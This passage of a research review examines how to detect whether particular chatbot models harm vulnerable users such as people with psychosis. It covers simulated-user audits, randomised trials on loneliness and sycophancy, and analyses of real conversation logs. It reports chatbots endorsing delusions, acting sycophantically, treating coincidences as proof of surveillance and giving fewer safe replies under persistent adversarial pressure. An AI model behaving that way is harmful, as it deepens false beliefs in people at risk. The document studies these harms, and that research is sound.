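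### Branching a conversation from one point

With simulated users, researchers can copy a conversation up to any point, change one message in one copy and let both continue. They can't do this in a trial with people, because a person can't return to an earlier point in a conversation and hear a different reply.

Weilnhammer and colleagues did this in about 500 conversations, finding the first chatbot reply in each that scored at least 7 for concerning behaviour. In one experiment, they rewrote the user message just before that reply so that the same user sounded less certain and more open to help. They had the chatbot answer both the original and the rewritten message. Replies to the rewritten message were less concerning by about 1.7 standard deviations of the paired differences (t = −38.3).

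The researchers had chosen these points because the recorded replies were bad, so any new reply would tend to look better by chance. To remove this bias, they also generated a new reply to the original message and compared the two new replies.

In the other experiment, they replaced the concerning reply itself with a safer one and let the conversation continue. The chatbot's next reply improved by about 0.4 standard deviations of the paired differences (t = −9.3). Over the next five replies, the branch with the safer reply scored 0.41 points lower on the ten-point scale, and the gap did not clearly narrow. So a bad reply makes later bad replies somewhat more likely, but most of the problem remains after it is replaced.

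Both experiments estimate what Fresh and Shin call a message effect, though they measure the chatbot's later behaviour, not harm to a person. The rewrites changed several things at once, including the user's certainty and the pressure on the chatbot, so the results don't show which change mattered.

These experiments compared messages within one chatbot. To study a person-by-model interaction, evaluators could give chatbots A and B the same unfinished conversation and compare their next replies, then repeat this with a matched conversation from a less vulnerable user. Aquilina and colleagues recommend replaying frozen conversations because their simulated users reacted to each reply, so conversations that began identically soon diverged. Later differences then reflected both the chatbot's current behaviour and its earlier influence on the conversation. However, a frozen conversation may put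 a chatbot in a situation it would have avoided. If A would have calmed the user down at the second message, its reply to the eighth message of B's conversation is weak evidence of how A behaves in ordinary use.

### What an adversarial user measures

SIM-VAIL's simulated users tried to make the chatbot fail, so the scores estimate what a determined user can elicit, not how often harm occurs. These measures can rank chatbots differently. In an invented example, chatbot A fails in 60% of adversarial conversations and chatbot B in 30%, but in ordinary conversations with people who have psychosis, A fails in 1% and B in 3%. B would do better in the audit, although A is safer in ordinary conversations with this group.

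Calculating a failure rate for the population requires both accurate failure rates for each profile and the share of real conversations that resemble each one. The grid instead gives all 30 profiles equal weight.

It is unclear how much the adversarial instructions matter. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) tested their effect on a small set of scenarios. Chatbots failed in 39.8% of conversations with the instructions and 35.9% without them, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from −3.7 to 12.0 percentage points, so the instructions may have no effect or a substantial one.

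ImpactBench is a much larger and newer audit, with 48,540 conversations and ten models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. Each scenario has a teenage and an adult version. Overall, the models supported independent reasoning less often and encouraged dependence more often with teenagers than with adults. This is a main effect of age, but evaluators can also use the matched versions to calculate an age-by-model interaction. The confidence intervals for the overall scores come from resampling the 809 behaviours being tested, so they reflect uncertainty from the choice of behaviours but not from differences among the teenagers who might use the chatbot.

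Conversation length is another limit. SIM-VAIL stopped at ten turns. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) tested three open models in longer conversations under persistent pressure and found that their share of safe replies fell from 85–100% at the first reply to 15–44% at the fifty-first.

A high score also does not mean that anyone was injured. The judge rates what the chatbot writes, and a simulated user cannot lose sleep or stop taking medication. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) describes a test that rates the severity of the user's risk at every turn, separately from whether the chatbot recognises it. Another language model writes the user's messages, so a rise in the user's risk reflects how that model predicts a person would react, although it may look like harm from the chatbot.

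Simulated users can therefore reveal interactions that arise because a chatbot answers people differently. They reveal much less about whether two people would react differently to the same answer, which is the case Kempermann and colleagues studied, or whether one of them would stay online late into the night.

### Whether simulated users can stand in for people

The doctors who assessed SIM-VAIL rated 80% of the simulated messages as broadly plausible or genuine. *VERA-MH* (2026), which describes another mental-health test with simulated users, warns against relying on such ratings. There is no agreed standard of realism, and the conversations clinicians know best are therapy sessions, where people speak much less directly than they do with chatbots. Simulated users may also reproduce stereotypes of a condition, which could make them seem more realistic to raters.

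Rating messages one at a time also can't reveal that all the simulated people are alike. Li and colleagues ran the same short patient profiles several times and measured how much the answers differed. Eeyore, an existing patient simulator, was highly repetitive when given little detail. Their own simulator, SimAI, produced the most varied patients, and 30 mental-health professionals and trainees gave it the highest average rating for authenticity, 4.6 out of 5. But they rated it below the best alternative for staying in role (3.9 compared with 4.5), so greater variety may reduce consistency. If simulated people vary less than real ones, s will be too small and evaluators will be too confident that a result applies to everyone.

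Simulated users can give realistic answers and still produce the wrong treatment effect. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) had three language models predict how 59,508 people in 62 countries would respond in an experiment with 11 messages about climate change. The models' errors in predicting individual answers were only 1.07 times as large as those of simple regressions, but their errors in predicting the messages' effects were 2.1 times as large. Across countries, the correlation between the two kinds of error was only 0.10.

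Choosing the prompt that best reproduced individual answers increased the error in the estimated effect in 8 of 9 comparisons. One reason is that the models linked behaviour too closely to belief. The correlation between belief in climate change and action was 0.11 in people, but ranged from 0.39 to 0.75 in the simulated answers, depending on the prompt.

A smaller study, *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (Wang and Hu, 2026), found a similar problem when language models replayed an experiment in which people saw the start of an AI's answer and chose whether to rely on it. The best simulated users misjudged the differences between subjects, such as mathematics and law, by an average of 8.3 percentage points. Repeating the experiment with people would give an error of about 3.5 points, and assuming no difference between subjects would give an error of 4.6.

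Both studies used small or older models, and newer ones may do better. *SimulatorArena* (2025) had a more favourable result. Its simulated users with detailed profiles rated AI assistants for mathematics tutoring and writing much as people did, with a correlation of about 0.7. But agreement about which assistant is better overall doesn't show that simulated users accurately reproduce differences between groups. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) compared simulated customers with real people in four countries and found that the simulation was least accurate for speakers of African American and Indian English. Changing the model that played the customer also shifted the assistants' success rates by up to 9 points.

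These results apply only partly to SIM-VAIL, because Li and Ji's language models had to predict how people would respond, whereas SIM-VAIL records what real chatbots wrote. An unrealistic simulated user distorts SIM-VAIL's results only if it changes the chatbot's replies. Even then, if it raises the scores of A and B by the same amount, the gap between them stays correct.

Errors in simulating users matter most when they affect some models more than others. Suppose model A recognises psychosis only when users state their suspicions openly, and model B never recognises it. If simulated users are open but real ones only hint, the audit will find that A protects people with psychosis better than B does, although neither would recognise it in real users. Weilnhammer and colleagues repeated the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5 as both simulated user and judge, and Claude's score rose from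 1.02 to 1.9. This was still the lowest score, but they did not repeat the other eight audits, so it is unknown whether the interaction between user and AI model depends on which model plays the user.

The main argument for simulated users is that it would be unethical to ask people with psychosis to keep pressing nine chatbots until one endorsed their delusions. With simulated users, researchers can look for dangerous combinations of user and model before a model is released, without putting patients at risk. A false alarm at that stage leads to some further testing, while a missed problem could hurt someone. Simulations are therefore a good way to decide where to look, though this argument doesn't make their estimates of harm more accurate.

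Evaluators can check the estimates without putting patients at risk. They could have clinicians play some of the same profiles, as Li and colleagues suggest, and see whether the gaps between chatbots persist. They could also run a harmless trial, such as one testing whether lonely and less lonely people accept wrong answers to trivia questions from two chatbots, and repeat it with simulated users. Following Li and Ji's argument, the simulation would pass only if it reproduced how much the gap between the chatbots differed between the two groups, however realistic its messages were.

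## What studies with people have found

Trials have found average harms from using chatbots and a few differences in who is affected, but they provide little evidence on whether one model is especially harmful to certain people. Most compare using AI with not using it, or test one feature of a chatbot. The main trials that randomly assign people to different models have measured political views, belief in conspiracy theories and economic decisions, not mental health.

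Suppose chatbots make people who live alone lonelier and have no effect on anyone else. This is a person-by-AI-use interaction. But if models A and B have this effect equally, there is no person-by-model interaction, and switching between them would not help people who live alone.

### Using AI compared with not using it

*Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026) reports the largest trial, which had 12,365 participants according to *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026). The researchers asked half of the participants, all French adults, to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the other half carried on as usual. By the end, the first group was lonelier and less satisfied with life than the second, reported more depressed feelings and ate more dinners alone. Osmonbekov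 adds that people generally found the conversations pleasant, so an evaluation based on users' ratings could have missed the harm.

Participants chose their own tool, so the trial can't compare models. If users of Le Chat, a French chatbot, fared worse than users of ChatGPT, it might be because different kinds of people chose each one.

The trial can test whether AI use affects some people more than others, but the paper's abstract reports only average effects. The trial's pre-analysis plan, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), lists five moderators: loneliness at the start, remote working, gender, age and relationship status. Because there are also five primary measures of well-being, the plan implies 25 interaction tests, of which about one would be significant by chance. The plan describes a correction for testing several outcomes but none for testing several moderators.

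None of the five is a psychiatric trait. The plan also divides loneliness at the median, which would make harm confined to the loneliest people hard to detect. If daily conversations harmed only the loneliest 2% of participants, by 0.5 standard deviations, those people would make up 4% of the lonelier half. The average harm in that half would be 0.02 standard deviations, about a fifth of the smallest difference between halves that a trial of this size could reliably detect.

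Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and used a browser extension to block 36 AI websites. Most participants used AI mainly for work and other practical tasks. Two weeks without AI reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations more than one day did (p = 0.03), and two weeks after the trial ended, the difference was 0.16. People in the two-week group also saw others in person more often. Some said they had asked friends or relatives for help they would normally have got from AI.

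Zhao and colleagues tested whether two factors changed the effect of giving up AI on loneliness. Daily time spent using AI did not significantly change it (p = 0.965), but the age of a person's ChatGPT account did (β = −0.109, p = 0.021). If that coefficient is the change per standard deviation of account age, giving up AI reduced loneliness by about 0.21 among people whose accounts were one standard deviation older than average and had almost no effect among people whose accounts were one standard deviation newer than average.

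The result barely remains statistically significant after Holm's correction for two tests (p = 0.042). Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes part of people's routines over time. But account age was not randomly assigned, and early adopters may differ from later ones in age, work or friendships. Uneven dropout is another concern, because 86% of the two-week group completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group.

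The third trial found a benefit. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné, 2026) studied 254 adults. Some had a single session of about 20 minutes with a chatbot built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which led them through a structured conversation that challenged beliefs such as "I'm not good enough". The others only answered surveys. Among the 171 people who completed the follow-up a week later, distress had fallen by 9.2 points in the chatbot group and 3.7 points in the survey-only group.

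None of the preregistered moderators was significant, including attachment anxiety (p = 0.165), time since the breakup (p = 0.807) and contact with the former partner (p = 0.606). This is weak evidence that the chatbot helped everyone equally. With 171 people, the trial had 80% power to detect a difference in benefit between two equal-sized groups only if that difference was at least about 6.8 points, which is more than the chatbot's average effect. If the chatbot had helped half of the participants by 8 points and the other half by 3, the trial would have had only about an even chance of detecting the difference.

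After seeing the data, Menzel and colleagues also tested whether the chatbot's effect varied by sex and age. The chatbot reduced distress by 11.4 points among men and 3.6 among women, relative to people of the same sex who didn't use it. This difference between men and women (p = 0.003) would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for the nine moderator tests the paper reports, but the result for age (p = 0.044) would not. However, only 51 men completed the follow-up, and estimates that reach significance in small groups tend to be too large. Menzel and colleagues treat both results as hypotheses for later studies.

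### AI compared with another person

In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather discuss a recent emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger. They then randomly assigned each person to one or the other for a five-minute text conversation, regardless of their preference. The analysis covers 944 people from two experiments, one with GPT-4o and the other with Claude Opus 4.6.

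People who had chosen AI rated it higher than the human partner for empathy and enjoyment, and were more eager to continue. People who had chosen a human did not rate AI significantly higher on any of these measures. Satisfaction is an exception to the paper's title because both groups found AI more satisfying than a human. The gap was 1.22 points for people who had chosen AI and 0.52 points for people who had chosen a human, so the difference between the groups (the interaction) was 0.70 points.

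A language-model judge rated the AI's replies as equally empathic whether or not people had wanted to talk to it, so the difference probably came from how people received the replies. Kempermann and colleagues studied this kind of susceptibility with written profiles.

The same trial found mostly a main effect on a different outcome. Afterwards, 70% of the people who had talked to AI said they would choose AI next time, compared with 46% of those who had talked to a human. The difference was about the same whether people had first wanted AI or a human. So whether a trial finds an interaction can depend on which outcome the researchers measure.

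Exclusions weakened the random assignment somewhat. After dropping people for reasons such as very short conversations, Shi and colleagues kept about 89% of those assigned to share their experience with AI but only about 78% of those assigned to share it with a human. The two experiments used different models, but people weren't randomly assigned to one experiment or the other, so comparing them wouldn't properly test whether a model's effects depend on who uses it.

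A pleasant conversation doesn't always make someone feel less lonely later. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week trial in which students texted a chatbot, texted another student or kept a journal. The chatbot expressed more empathy than the human partners, but only the students who texted another student became less lonely.

### Changing the voice or the topic

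In a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, 981 people used versions of ChatGPT that differed in two features. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three modes (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) and one of three conversation types (personal, non-personal or open-ended), which made nine groups of about 109 people. Everyone used the same underlying model, so the trial could show whether a feature's effect depended on the person, but not whether a model's effect did.

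In the current version of the results, the assigned voice and topic had no significant effect on loneliness, socialising, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use. An early version described advantages of voice that faded among heavy users. Even if that pattern were real, amount of use would not be a moderator, because it comes after assignment.

Across all nine groups, people who used the chatbot more had worse outcomes. People who trusted it more, or found it more socially attractive, tended to be more dependent on it and to have more problems with their use. These associations don't show that the chatbot affected some people differently from others. Loneliness may lead people to use a chatbot more, and dependence may lead them to trust it more.

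*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a companion report on the same participants, found that people's well-being at the start predicted their well-being at the end. Clinical researchers would call initial well-being a predictor, but it is not necessarily a moderator. Participants also became less lonely over the four weeks while socialising less. Everyone used the chatbot, so neither change can be attributed to it. The French trial, which had a comparison group, found that AI conversations increased loneliness.

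The study first measured dependence and problematic use at the end of week 1. If one version of the chatbot had made people dependent within days, the analysis would have treated that early harm as part of their starting point.

Shi and colleagues later reanalysed the trial and found that people's preferences had shifted from humans towards AI only when conversations turned personal. This shift depended on what people discussed, and it could be the same for everyone.

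### Making the chatbot more sycophantic

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, asked 1,510 American adults to each make ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much of $3 to give to a stranger or how to invest some money. For each decision, participants first said which way they were leaning. The researchers then randomly assigned them to have no conversation, talk to an ordinary chatbot or talk to a sycophantic one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning. They also randomly varied which model the chatbot used.

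The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised supported the person's leaning, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic version. The table shows how each chatbot changed people's final choices compared with no conversation, in standard deviations.

| | Leaning towards the higher option | Leaning towards the lower option | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
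| Ordinary chatbot | −0.11 | +0.10 | −0.22 |
| More sycophantic chatbot | −0.01 | +0.02 | −0.03 |
| More sycophantic minus ordinary | +0.10 | −0.08 | +0.18 |

The ordinary chatbot pulled both groups towards the middle, which Conlon and Schwardmann call depolarisation. In the terms used for harm, this is a crossover interaction between a person's leaning and AI use. If the two groups were the same size, the average effect on choices would be almost zero, because the chatbot moved them in opposite directions. The bottom right figure is an interaction between leaning and sycophancy, and is clearly distinguishable from zero (p < 0.001).

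This is good evidence that a chatbot feature can affect people differently depending on what they already think. But a leaning applies to a single decision and is not a lasting trait of the person. The average result was also reassuring, although 82% of the 249 experts Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had predicted that the ordinary chatbot would push people further in the direction they were leaning. The ordinary chatbot also made people's answers more accurate in tasks with a correct answer.

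More lasting traits were tested only in the comparison between the ordinary chatbot and no conversation. The chatbot moved people who used AI at least weekly towards the middle more than it moved others (p = 0.02), but this difference would not be significant after a Bonferroni correction for the five comparisons. The chatbot's effect did not differ significantly by whether people used AI for personal decisions, used it for work, worried about sycophancy or worried about flattery. These tests can show whether the effect of using the ordinary chatbot depends on the person, but not whether frequent users respond differently to added sycophancy.

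The experiment had enough data to test whether the effect of added sycophancy differed between large groups. That effect has a standard error of roughly 0.035, so the difference in the effect between two equal groups would have a standard error of about 0.07. The experiment could detect a difference of at least about 0.20, which is slightly larger than the effect of sycophancy itself. A group making up 2% of participants would contain only 30 people, and the difference would need to be about 0.70 to be detected.

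Decisions about small sums may also be a poor guide to sycophancy in personal disputes. Conlon and Schwardmann cite another experiment in which a sycophantic chatbot made people less willing to repair a conflict than a chatbot instructed to be the opposite did.

### Assigning people to different models

Conlon and Schwardmann also randomly assigned GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 to each conversation. GPT-5.2 pulled people towards the middle slightly more, but the difference was not always significant. They don't report whether the difference varied between kinds of people.

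*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) compared six models. The researchers randomly assigned 4,088 Americans to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Three-quarters of the participants discussed policy proposals on one of 12 topics, such as tax reform, with their assigned model, and the rest discussed travel with it. The researchers then compared changes in participants' views with the changes seen in earlier deliberative polls, in which ordinary citizens had read balanced material, questioned experts and discussed the same proposals.

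The conversations changed people's views in broadly the same directions as the polls had, and the six models had similar effects. On one topic, emissions targets, the difference between models had a p-value of 0.01, but it was not significant after correcting for testing 12 topics.

Similar averages don't rule out a person-by-model interaction. Hewitt and colleagues found that the correlation with the polls held within groups defined by political party and initial attitudes, but this doesn't test whether the gap between two models differs between groups.

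Costello and colleagues' fourth study also randomly assigned participants to models, but its groups were too small to show whether the gap between models varied from person to person.

### The smallest interactions these trials could detect

The table shows the smallest interaction, in standard deviations, that each design had 80% power to detect, calculated with the earlier power formula. The calculation doesn't account for dropout or for people who didn't follow their instructions.

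| Comparison | People | Two equal groups | A 2% group | Members of the 2% group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fréget and colleagues: daily AI conversations or usual behaviour | 12,365 | 0.10 | 0.36 | 247 |
| Hewitt and colleagues: any two models, all topics together | about 1,022 | 0.35 | 1.25 | 20 |
| MIT and OpenAI trial: any two of text, neutral voice and engaging voice | about 654 | 0.44 | 1.56 | 13 |
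| Zhao and colleagues: two weeks or one day without AI | 625 | 0.45 | 1.60 | 13 |
| Menzel and colleagues: chatbot session or surveys only | 254 | 0.70 | 2.51 | 5 |

Giving up AI had an average effect of 0.10 in Zhao and colleagues' trial. Only the French trial was large enough to detect an interaction that large between equally sized groups. If one group made up only 2% of participants, even the French trial could detect an interaction only if it were more than three times as large. The other trials could detect harm in a group that small only if the harm were very large.

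Researchers can detect interactions smaller than these figures by adjusting for each person's starting score. If starting and final scores have a correlation of 0.7, the smallest detectable interaction falls by about 29%. Measuring each person repeatedly also helps. Zhao and colleagues' results imply a standard error of about 0.045 for the average effect, compared with 0.08 from the simple formula, so their trial could probably detect an interaction of about 0.25 between equal groups.

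Dropout and non-compliance make differences in effect between groups harder to detect. Fréget and colleagues planned for 20% of participants to drop out, which would raise the smallest difference the French trial could detect to 0.11 between equal groups and 0.40 for a 2% group. If only half of the people asked to talk to AI every day changed their habits, the difference in effect among those who did would have to be twice as large to be detected, or about 0.23 between equal groups and 0.80 for a 2% group.

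### The case that people respond much alike

Some political scientists argue that persuasive messages usually move different groups in the same direction and by similar amounts. If chatbots work this way, their average effects are a good guide to their effects on almost everyone, and a search for vulnerable groups will mostly find statistical noise.

The experiments with chatbots support this view. In the trial by Hewitt and colleagues, the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' average views changed by only 0.03 points on a scale from 0 to 10 (p = 0.71), as would be expected if both parties had moved together. In Costello and colleagues' studies, politics, religiosity, race and age did not reliably affect how far a chatbot moved people's beliefs. These comparisons involve large groups, so they are more informative than the breakup trial's null results.

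But even in those studies, people did not all respond the same way. Trust in AI predicted how much Costello and colleagues' participants changed their views. The party gap is an average over many questions, so it could have widened on some and narrowed on others. People's views also became slightly more spread out, by about 0.1 points, after they talked to a chatbot about policy, although the difference from the travel conversations was not statistically significant (p = 0.07).

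Another reason to doubt that the same would hold for psychiatric harm is that such harm often involves crossing a threshold. Suppose, using invented figures, that people become delusional when their suspicion of others exceeds 3. Suspicion averages 0 among ordinary users and 2 among vulnerable users, and follows a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1 within each group. A chatbot that raises everyone's suspicion by 0.2 increases the share of ordinary users who are delusional from 0.13% to 0.26%, and the share of vulnerable users from 15.9% to 21.2%. It adds about 44 times as many cases per vulnerable user as per ordinary user, even though it raises everyone's suspicion equally.

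Persuasion trials also leave out much of what could make people's responses differ. Conversations in the trial by Hewitt and colleagues lasted about ten minutes on average, so it could not test the effects of talking all night. The topics were also unlikely to make the models reply differently to a person with psychosis, whereas Aquilina and colleagues' simulated users received very different replies when they described a delusion. Although the similar responses of Democrats and Republicans are good evidence about political persuasion, they are therefore weak evidence about mental illness.

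### Surveys of people who use AI companions

Surveys of people who use chatbots for companionship suggest much larger differences between users. In these surveys, well-being tends to be lower among people who rely heavily on a chatbot and have few human relationships. A natural interpretation is that companion chatbots harm isolated people most.

The same pattern can appear when companions have no effect. Suppose half of isolated people score 6 out of 10 for loneliness and the other half score 8. If 20% of the first half and 60% of the second use a companion, isolated users average 7.5 and isolated non-users 6.7. If all sociable people score 3, users and non-users among them also average 3. A survey would then link companion use to greater loneliness only among isolated people. Zhao and colleagues cite existing differences between users and non-users as a reason for running a randomised trial.

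Their trial gives some evidence against the idea that heavy users are especially affected. If they were, giving up AI should have helped them most, but the estimated difference was almost exactly zero. Assuming a standard error similar to the one for account age, the 95% interval runs from about −0.09 to 0.09 per standard deviation of daily use. But the trial included few people who used AI mainly for company, and a fifth of participants said they had never used it socially. A trial of isolated people who use AI for company could find a different result.

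### Enrolling vulnerable people

Testing whether one model is worse for people with a history of psychosis would eventually require enrolling such people. The objection is that researchers would be giving some of them a chatbot they suspect is harmful. But some of these people already use chatbots, and excluding them from trials leaves developers to design protections for them without good evidence.

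Medical researchers generally consider random assignment acceptable when there is real uncertainty about which option is better, a condition called equipoise. A study comparing two models that people already use can meet this condition, but one that assigns people to a chatbot deliberately altered to endorse delusions could not. Correcting a chatbot's false claims afterwards worked in Costello and colleagues' first study, but researchers can't rely on a debriefing to reverse a psychotic episode.

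Trials that remove a risk are easier to justify than trials that add one. Researchers could randomly assign people who already use a chatbot late at night to keep using it as usual or to have it blocked after midnight. They could also compare a person's usual model with and without an added protection. Nobody would face more risk, except people who depend on the chatbot for company and might suffer when they lose access. Researchers could reduce that risk by withdrawing access gradually and offering contact with a person.

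Researchers also need to notice when a participant is getting worse. The French trial's registration, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (2026), states that the team never accesses or records what people discuss with AI. This protects privacy but prevents the team from helping someone who tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts. In a trial with high-risk participants, researchers would need either to get consent to check conversations for danger signs, or to ask short daily questions about sleep and mood and have a clinician ready to phone anyone whose answers worsen.

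Comparing the two groups during the trial would not protect people quickly enough. The earlier design with two equal groups has 251 vulnerable participants. If their risk of hospital admission is 1% with model A and 2% with model B, researchers should expect about one admission with A and two or three with B, which is far too few to tell the models apart. The rules for taking someone off a model must therefore depend on that person's own condition. An independent safety committee can still stop the whole trial if several people deteriorate.

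Zhao and colleagues paid an $80 bonus only to people who went the full two weeks without AI. That is reasonable for healthy volunteers, but it could pressure a struggling participant to continue, so a trial with vulnerable people should also pay those who leave early. Researchers should also check that participants understand the risks, and check again later if their condition may affect their judgement.

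These safeguards limit what a trial can measure. Excluding people in acute crisis leaves out some of those most likely to be harmed, and stepping in at the first sign of trouble prevents many of the serious outcomes researchers want to count. A safe trial would therefore have to rely on early signs of harm, and researchers would need data from people outside the trial to learn how often those signs lead to hospital admission.

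## Finding rare interactions in records of real use

Psychosis and suicide are among the most serious harms that people attribute to chatbots, but trials are too small to count them. The review *Antidepressants and Suicide Risk* puts the average suicide rate internationally at 13 per 100,000 people a year. At that rate, researchers would have to run the 28-day French trial, with its 12,365 participants, about eight times to expect one suicide. The number of runs needed would probably be even higher, because trials usually exclude people who are acutely suicidal.

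Records of ordinary use cover far more people. OpenAI estimates that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% indicate potential suicidal planning or intent, according to the news report *OpenAI enhances ChatGPT's responses to mental health concerns*. OpenAI reported 500 million weekly users in spring 2025, and 0.07% of them would be 350,000 people. These estimates include people who were already ill, so they don't show how often ChatGPT causes harm.

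### What 1.5 million conversations contain

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,499,397 conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week of December 2025. To protect privacy, language models rather than people read the conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5 first removed those with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, which left 110,233. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each of these from "none" to "severe" on several scales.

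One scale measures reality distortion potential, the risk that a conversation leaves the user with false beliefs. A severe rating means Claude confirmed a delusion or made up information. In some conversations rated severe, Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof that the user was under surveillance. Another scale measures the user's vulnerability. On that scale, "severe" means something like an acute crisis or an immediate threat to safety.

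Opus rated the potential for reality distortion as severe in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,100, and user vulnerability as severe in about one in 300. Moderate or severe risks of distorted beliefs, moral judgements or actions became more common as vulnerability increased. In 0.048% of conversations, the user showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe risks got a thumbs-up more often than average, so a company that waits for complaints would miss many of them.

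It is uncertain how many of the 1,100 severe ratings are correct. Sharma and colleagues compared Opus's ratings with a person's on 50 conversations, each rated on seven scales. The two ratings were identical 74% of the time and within one level of each other 96% of the time. But if Opus wrongly gave a severe rating to 0.7% of the conversations that passed the first screening, those mistakes would make up about two-thirds of the 1,100. Fifty conversations are too few to rule out an error rate that low.

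### Why the association is not yet an interaction

The link between vulnerability and risk could be the same whichever model people use, which would make it a main effect. To test for an interaction, researchers have to compare the link across models.

The week's conversations involved several models. In a separate sample from the same week, Claude Sonnet 4.5 handled 62% of conversations, Haiku 4.5 22% and Opus 4.5 13%. But nobody assigned users to models at random, and people in crisis may have preferred one of them.

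Comparing periods before and after a new release doesn't solve this problem. Sharma and colleagues also analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe risks became more common, particularly after May 2025, around when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. Signs of vulnerability also became more common, perhaps because different people were rating conversations or because users had become more willing to confide in Claude. The increase was gradual, and Sharma and colleagues do not attribute it to any one cause.

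Another problem is that Opus judged both the user's vulnerability and the risk of harm from the same text. Under its instructions, endorsing a false belief is more serious when the stakes are high, such as in a mental health crisis. The same reply can therefore get a worse rating because the user is in crisis. Some ratings of harm also depend largely on the user's behaviour. For example, severe "action distortion potential" means the user hands over many decisions to Claude.

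Even a few mistakes that affect both ratings can create a strong association between them. Suppose 300 users in 100,000 conversations are severely vulnerable and 70 conversations are severely distorting, with no connection between the two. The judge also misclassifies 50 novelists' drafts as real confessions and gives them severe ratings on both scales. It will rate 50 of the 350 apparently vulnerable users' conversations as distorting (14%), compared with 70 of the other 99,650 (0.07%). Vulnerability will seem to multiply the risk by about 200.

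The conversation may also have caused the vulnerability. If someone is calm at the first message and terrified by the fiftieth, a judge who reads the whole exchange will see them as vulnerable. The judge may not be able to tell from a single transcript how the person was beforehand, so the vulnerability rating may not measure a moderator.

### Comparing only the people who came to harm

If a company assigns versions of a chatbot to users at random, as OpenAI did in its A/B test of the GPT-4o update, researchers can estimate an interaction from the harmed users alone. Epidemiologists call this a case-only design.

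Suppose a company randomly assigns 200,000 users to version A or B, half to each, and 2% of users are vulnerable. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Version A | Version B | Risk with B divided by risk with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable users harmed | 10 of 2,000 | 60 of 2,000 | 6 |
| Other users harmed | 49 of 98,000 | 49 of 98,000 | 1 |

B multiplies the risk by 6 for vulnerable users and does not change it for others, so the multiplicative interaction is 6/1 = 6. Researchers can get the same answer without knowing how many users were unharmed. They divide the odds that a harmed user of B is vulnerable (60/49) by the odds that a harmed user of A is vulnerable (10/49):

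(60/49) / (10/49) = 6.

To see why this works, let N be the number of users, v the share who are vulnerable and p the share assigned to B. Each r is the risk in one group, with V for vulnerable users and O for others. Because assignment is random, the share p is the same in both groups, apart from chance. The expected numbers of harmed users are

vulnerable, B: N × v × p × r(V,B)

vulnerable, A: N × v × (1 − p) × r(V,A)

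others, B: N × (1 − v) × p × r(O,B)

others, A: N × (1 − v) × (1 − p) × r(O,A).

Multiply the first by the fourth, then divide by the second times the third. N, v and p all cancel, leaving

[r(V,B)/r(V,A)] / [r(O,B)/r(O,A)],

which is the risk ratio for vulnerable users divided by the risk ratio for others. *Design and analysis issues in gene and environment studies* gives a version of this result for the interaction coefficient in logistic regression. That version compares odds ratios, so it also requires the harm to be rare. In the example, their ratio is about 6.15 instead of 6.

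The confidence interval also needs only the four counts. The logarithm of the ratio has a standard error of

√(1/60 + 1/49 + 1/10 + 1/49) = 0.40,

which gives a 95% interval of roughly 2.8 to 13. Most of the uncertainty comes from the ten vulnerable users harmed by A.

An analysis of all 200,000 users would add four more terms to the standard error formula for the groups of unharmed people, as *Case-only approach applied in environmental epidemiology* explains. Those groups are so large that the standard error would hardly change. The advantage of using only cases is that researchers need to check the vulnerability of 168 people instead of 200,000. If they instead compared the 168 with an equal number of randomly chosen unharmed users, they would expect only three or four of the unharmed users to be vulnerable, and the confidence interval would run from about 0.6 to 60.

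Because the company assigned half of users to each version, the counts also give the risk ratio within each group, 60/10 and 49/49. They don't show how common the harm is in each group. B harms 50 more vulnerable users than A, which is 25 extra cases per 1,000 vulnerable users if 2% of all users are vulnerable, but 5 per 1,000 if 10% are. To calculate the additive interaction, which matters more for most decisions about protecting people, researchers also need to know what share of users are vulnerable. They could estimate this by surveying a random sample of users.

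### When the ratio misleads

The cancellation fails if vulnerable users are more likely than others to have version B. Suppose both versions are equally harmful, but 60% of vulnerable users choose B, compared with 20% of others. The odds of having B are then 1.5 for vulnerable users and 0.25 for others. The ratio of these odds is 6, and it will also be 6 among harmed users, although there is no interaction.

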